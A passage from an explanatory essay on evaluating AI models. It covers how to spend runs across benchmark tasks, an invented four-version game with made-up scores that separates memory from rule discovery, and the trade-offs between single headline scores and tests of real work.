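where T is the standard deviation of the model's true scores across tasks, and R is the standard deviation across runs of the same task. Suppose that T is 30 points, R is 20 points, and the researchers can afford 100 runs. Running 25 tasks four times each gives a standard error of 6.3 points, while running 100 tasks once each gives 3.6. New tasks are therefore a better use of money than repeated runs if the aim is a precise average. Repeated runs are still necessary for finding out how reliably a model does any one task.

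### One game in four versions

A single game can separate memory from reasoning if designers change what they give the player. In one invented game, the player walks past 40 locked doors, each marked with one of five symbols and opened by one of four coloured keys. The player chooses a key, then sees the right colour and moves on. Each time a symbol comes back, its colour moves one step through the cycle red, yellow, green, blue, then back to red. The first door with each symbol shows its colour in advance and does not count. A player who guessed at random would get 25 percent of the other doors right.

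The designers vary whether the player gets a list of all earlier doors and their colours, and whether the player is told the rule or has to discover it. Without the list, both people and models can keep only a 20-word note, which is enough for the latest colour of each symbol. To enforce this limit on models, the software has to delete earlier doors from their context. Each person plays only one version, and a model starts every round with an empty context, so neither carries over a rule learned earlier.

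All the scores in this table are invented:

| Percent correct | List, rule explained | List, rule hidden | No list, rule explained | No list, rule hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 80 | 90 | 65 |
| Model A | 96 | 82 | 45 | 35 |
| Model B | 97 | 4 | 92 | 6 |
| Model C | 96 | 82 | 90 | 30 |
| Model D | 27 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| Model E | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 |

Model A has a memory problem. It finds the rule as well as people do when it has the list, but loses track of the colours when it doesn't.

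**Model B** remembers well but doesn't discover the rule. Its score of 4 percent is far below chance, possibly because it tends to choose the last colour it saw with each symbol. A player who always did this would score 0, because the colour always changes. If most of Model B's wrong answers are the last colour seen, it remembers the past correctly but wrongly expects it to repeat, which would be a real case of good memory and below-chance reasoning in the same model.

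**Model C** can remember and can discover a rule, but it cannot do both at once. The size of this problem is

combined effect = (list, explained) − (list, hidden) − (no list, explained) + (no list, hidden)

which is 96 − 82 − 90 + 30 = −46 for Model C and −9 for people. Some loss is normal, because a player who doesn't know the rule also doesn't know what to write in the note.

Model D scores at chance even when it has the list and the rule. It may be unable to read the symbols, follow the instructions or answer in the right format, so its other scores are not evidence about its memory or rule discovery. The designers should test it on a text version of the game before drawing any conclusions.

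Model E beats people in every version of this game, so the game is too easy to reveal a weakness in the model. Designers need to have harder versions ready, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly.

The combined effect is less precise than the scores it comes from. If each score has a standard error of 4 points, the combined effect has a standard error of 8, so the −9 for people could be chance but Model C's −46 could not. One game is not enough to measure an ability. This one tests whether players can discover one rule and involves no planning, so a benchmark would need dozens of games with different rules, including games that require planning a route or a sequence of moves. Each game would also need four groups of people.

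### Headline scores and tests of real work

Many users of benchmarks need one number. A company choosing among 20 models has little time to compare 20 profiles. A single score with a fixed formula also makes it harder for developers to advertise only their model's strongest ability.

Another advantage of tests of real work is that people can interpret them without a theory of intelligence. If a client would accept the finished project, it hardly matters whether the agent relied on memory or reasoning. Developers and sceptics cannot easily dismiss results they dislike as products of an artificial test. The results are also closer to what most people care about, such as which jobs AI can do.

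Dhar and colleagues warn that developers who optimise for intelligence tests may neglect practical usefulness. Although most benchmarks rank models in a similar order, a model's rank on intelligence tests can differ from its rank on everyday tasks, so practical tasks are worth testing directly.

Both alternatives have drawbacks. A headline score can hide a complete gap in one ability, and it changes with the weight given to each ability. Real work is expensive to test because someone has to collect the projects, pay professionals to do them and judge the results. This may be why fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Results from tests of real work also apply mainly to the kinds of work in the sample.

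Burnell and colleagues see tests of abilities and tests of real work as complementary. They consider it essential to test a system on the actual work before deploying it, and would use ability tests to explain its failures. For example, a company that wants an agent to handle refunds should try it on a few hundred past requests, and needs an ability profile only if the agent fails. A headline score is enough for shortlisting models or tracking progress over several years.

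An ability profile is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix, or to anyone predicting performance on untested work. It is also the best evidence for or against a claim of human-level general intelligence, since a system could do well on thousands of short projects and still be unable to remember a client from one week to the next.
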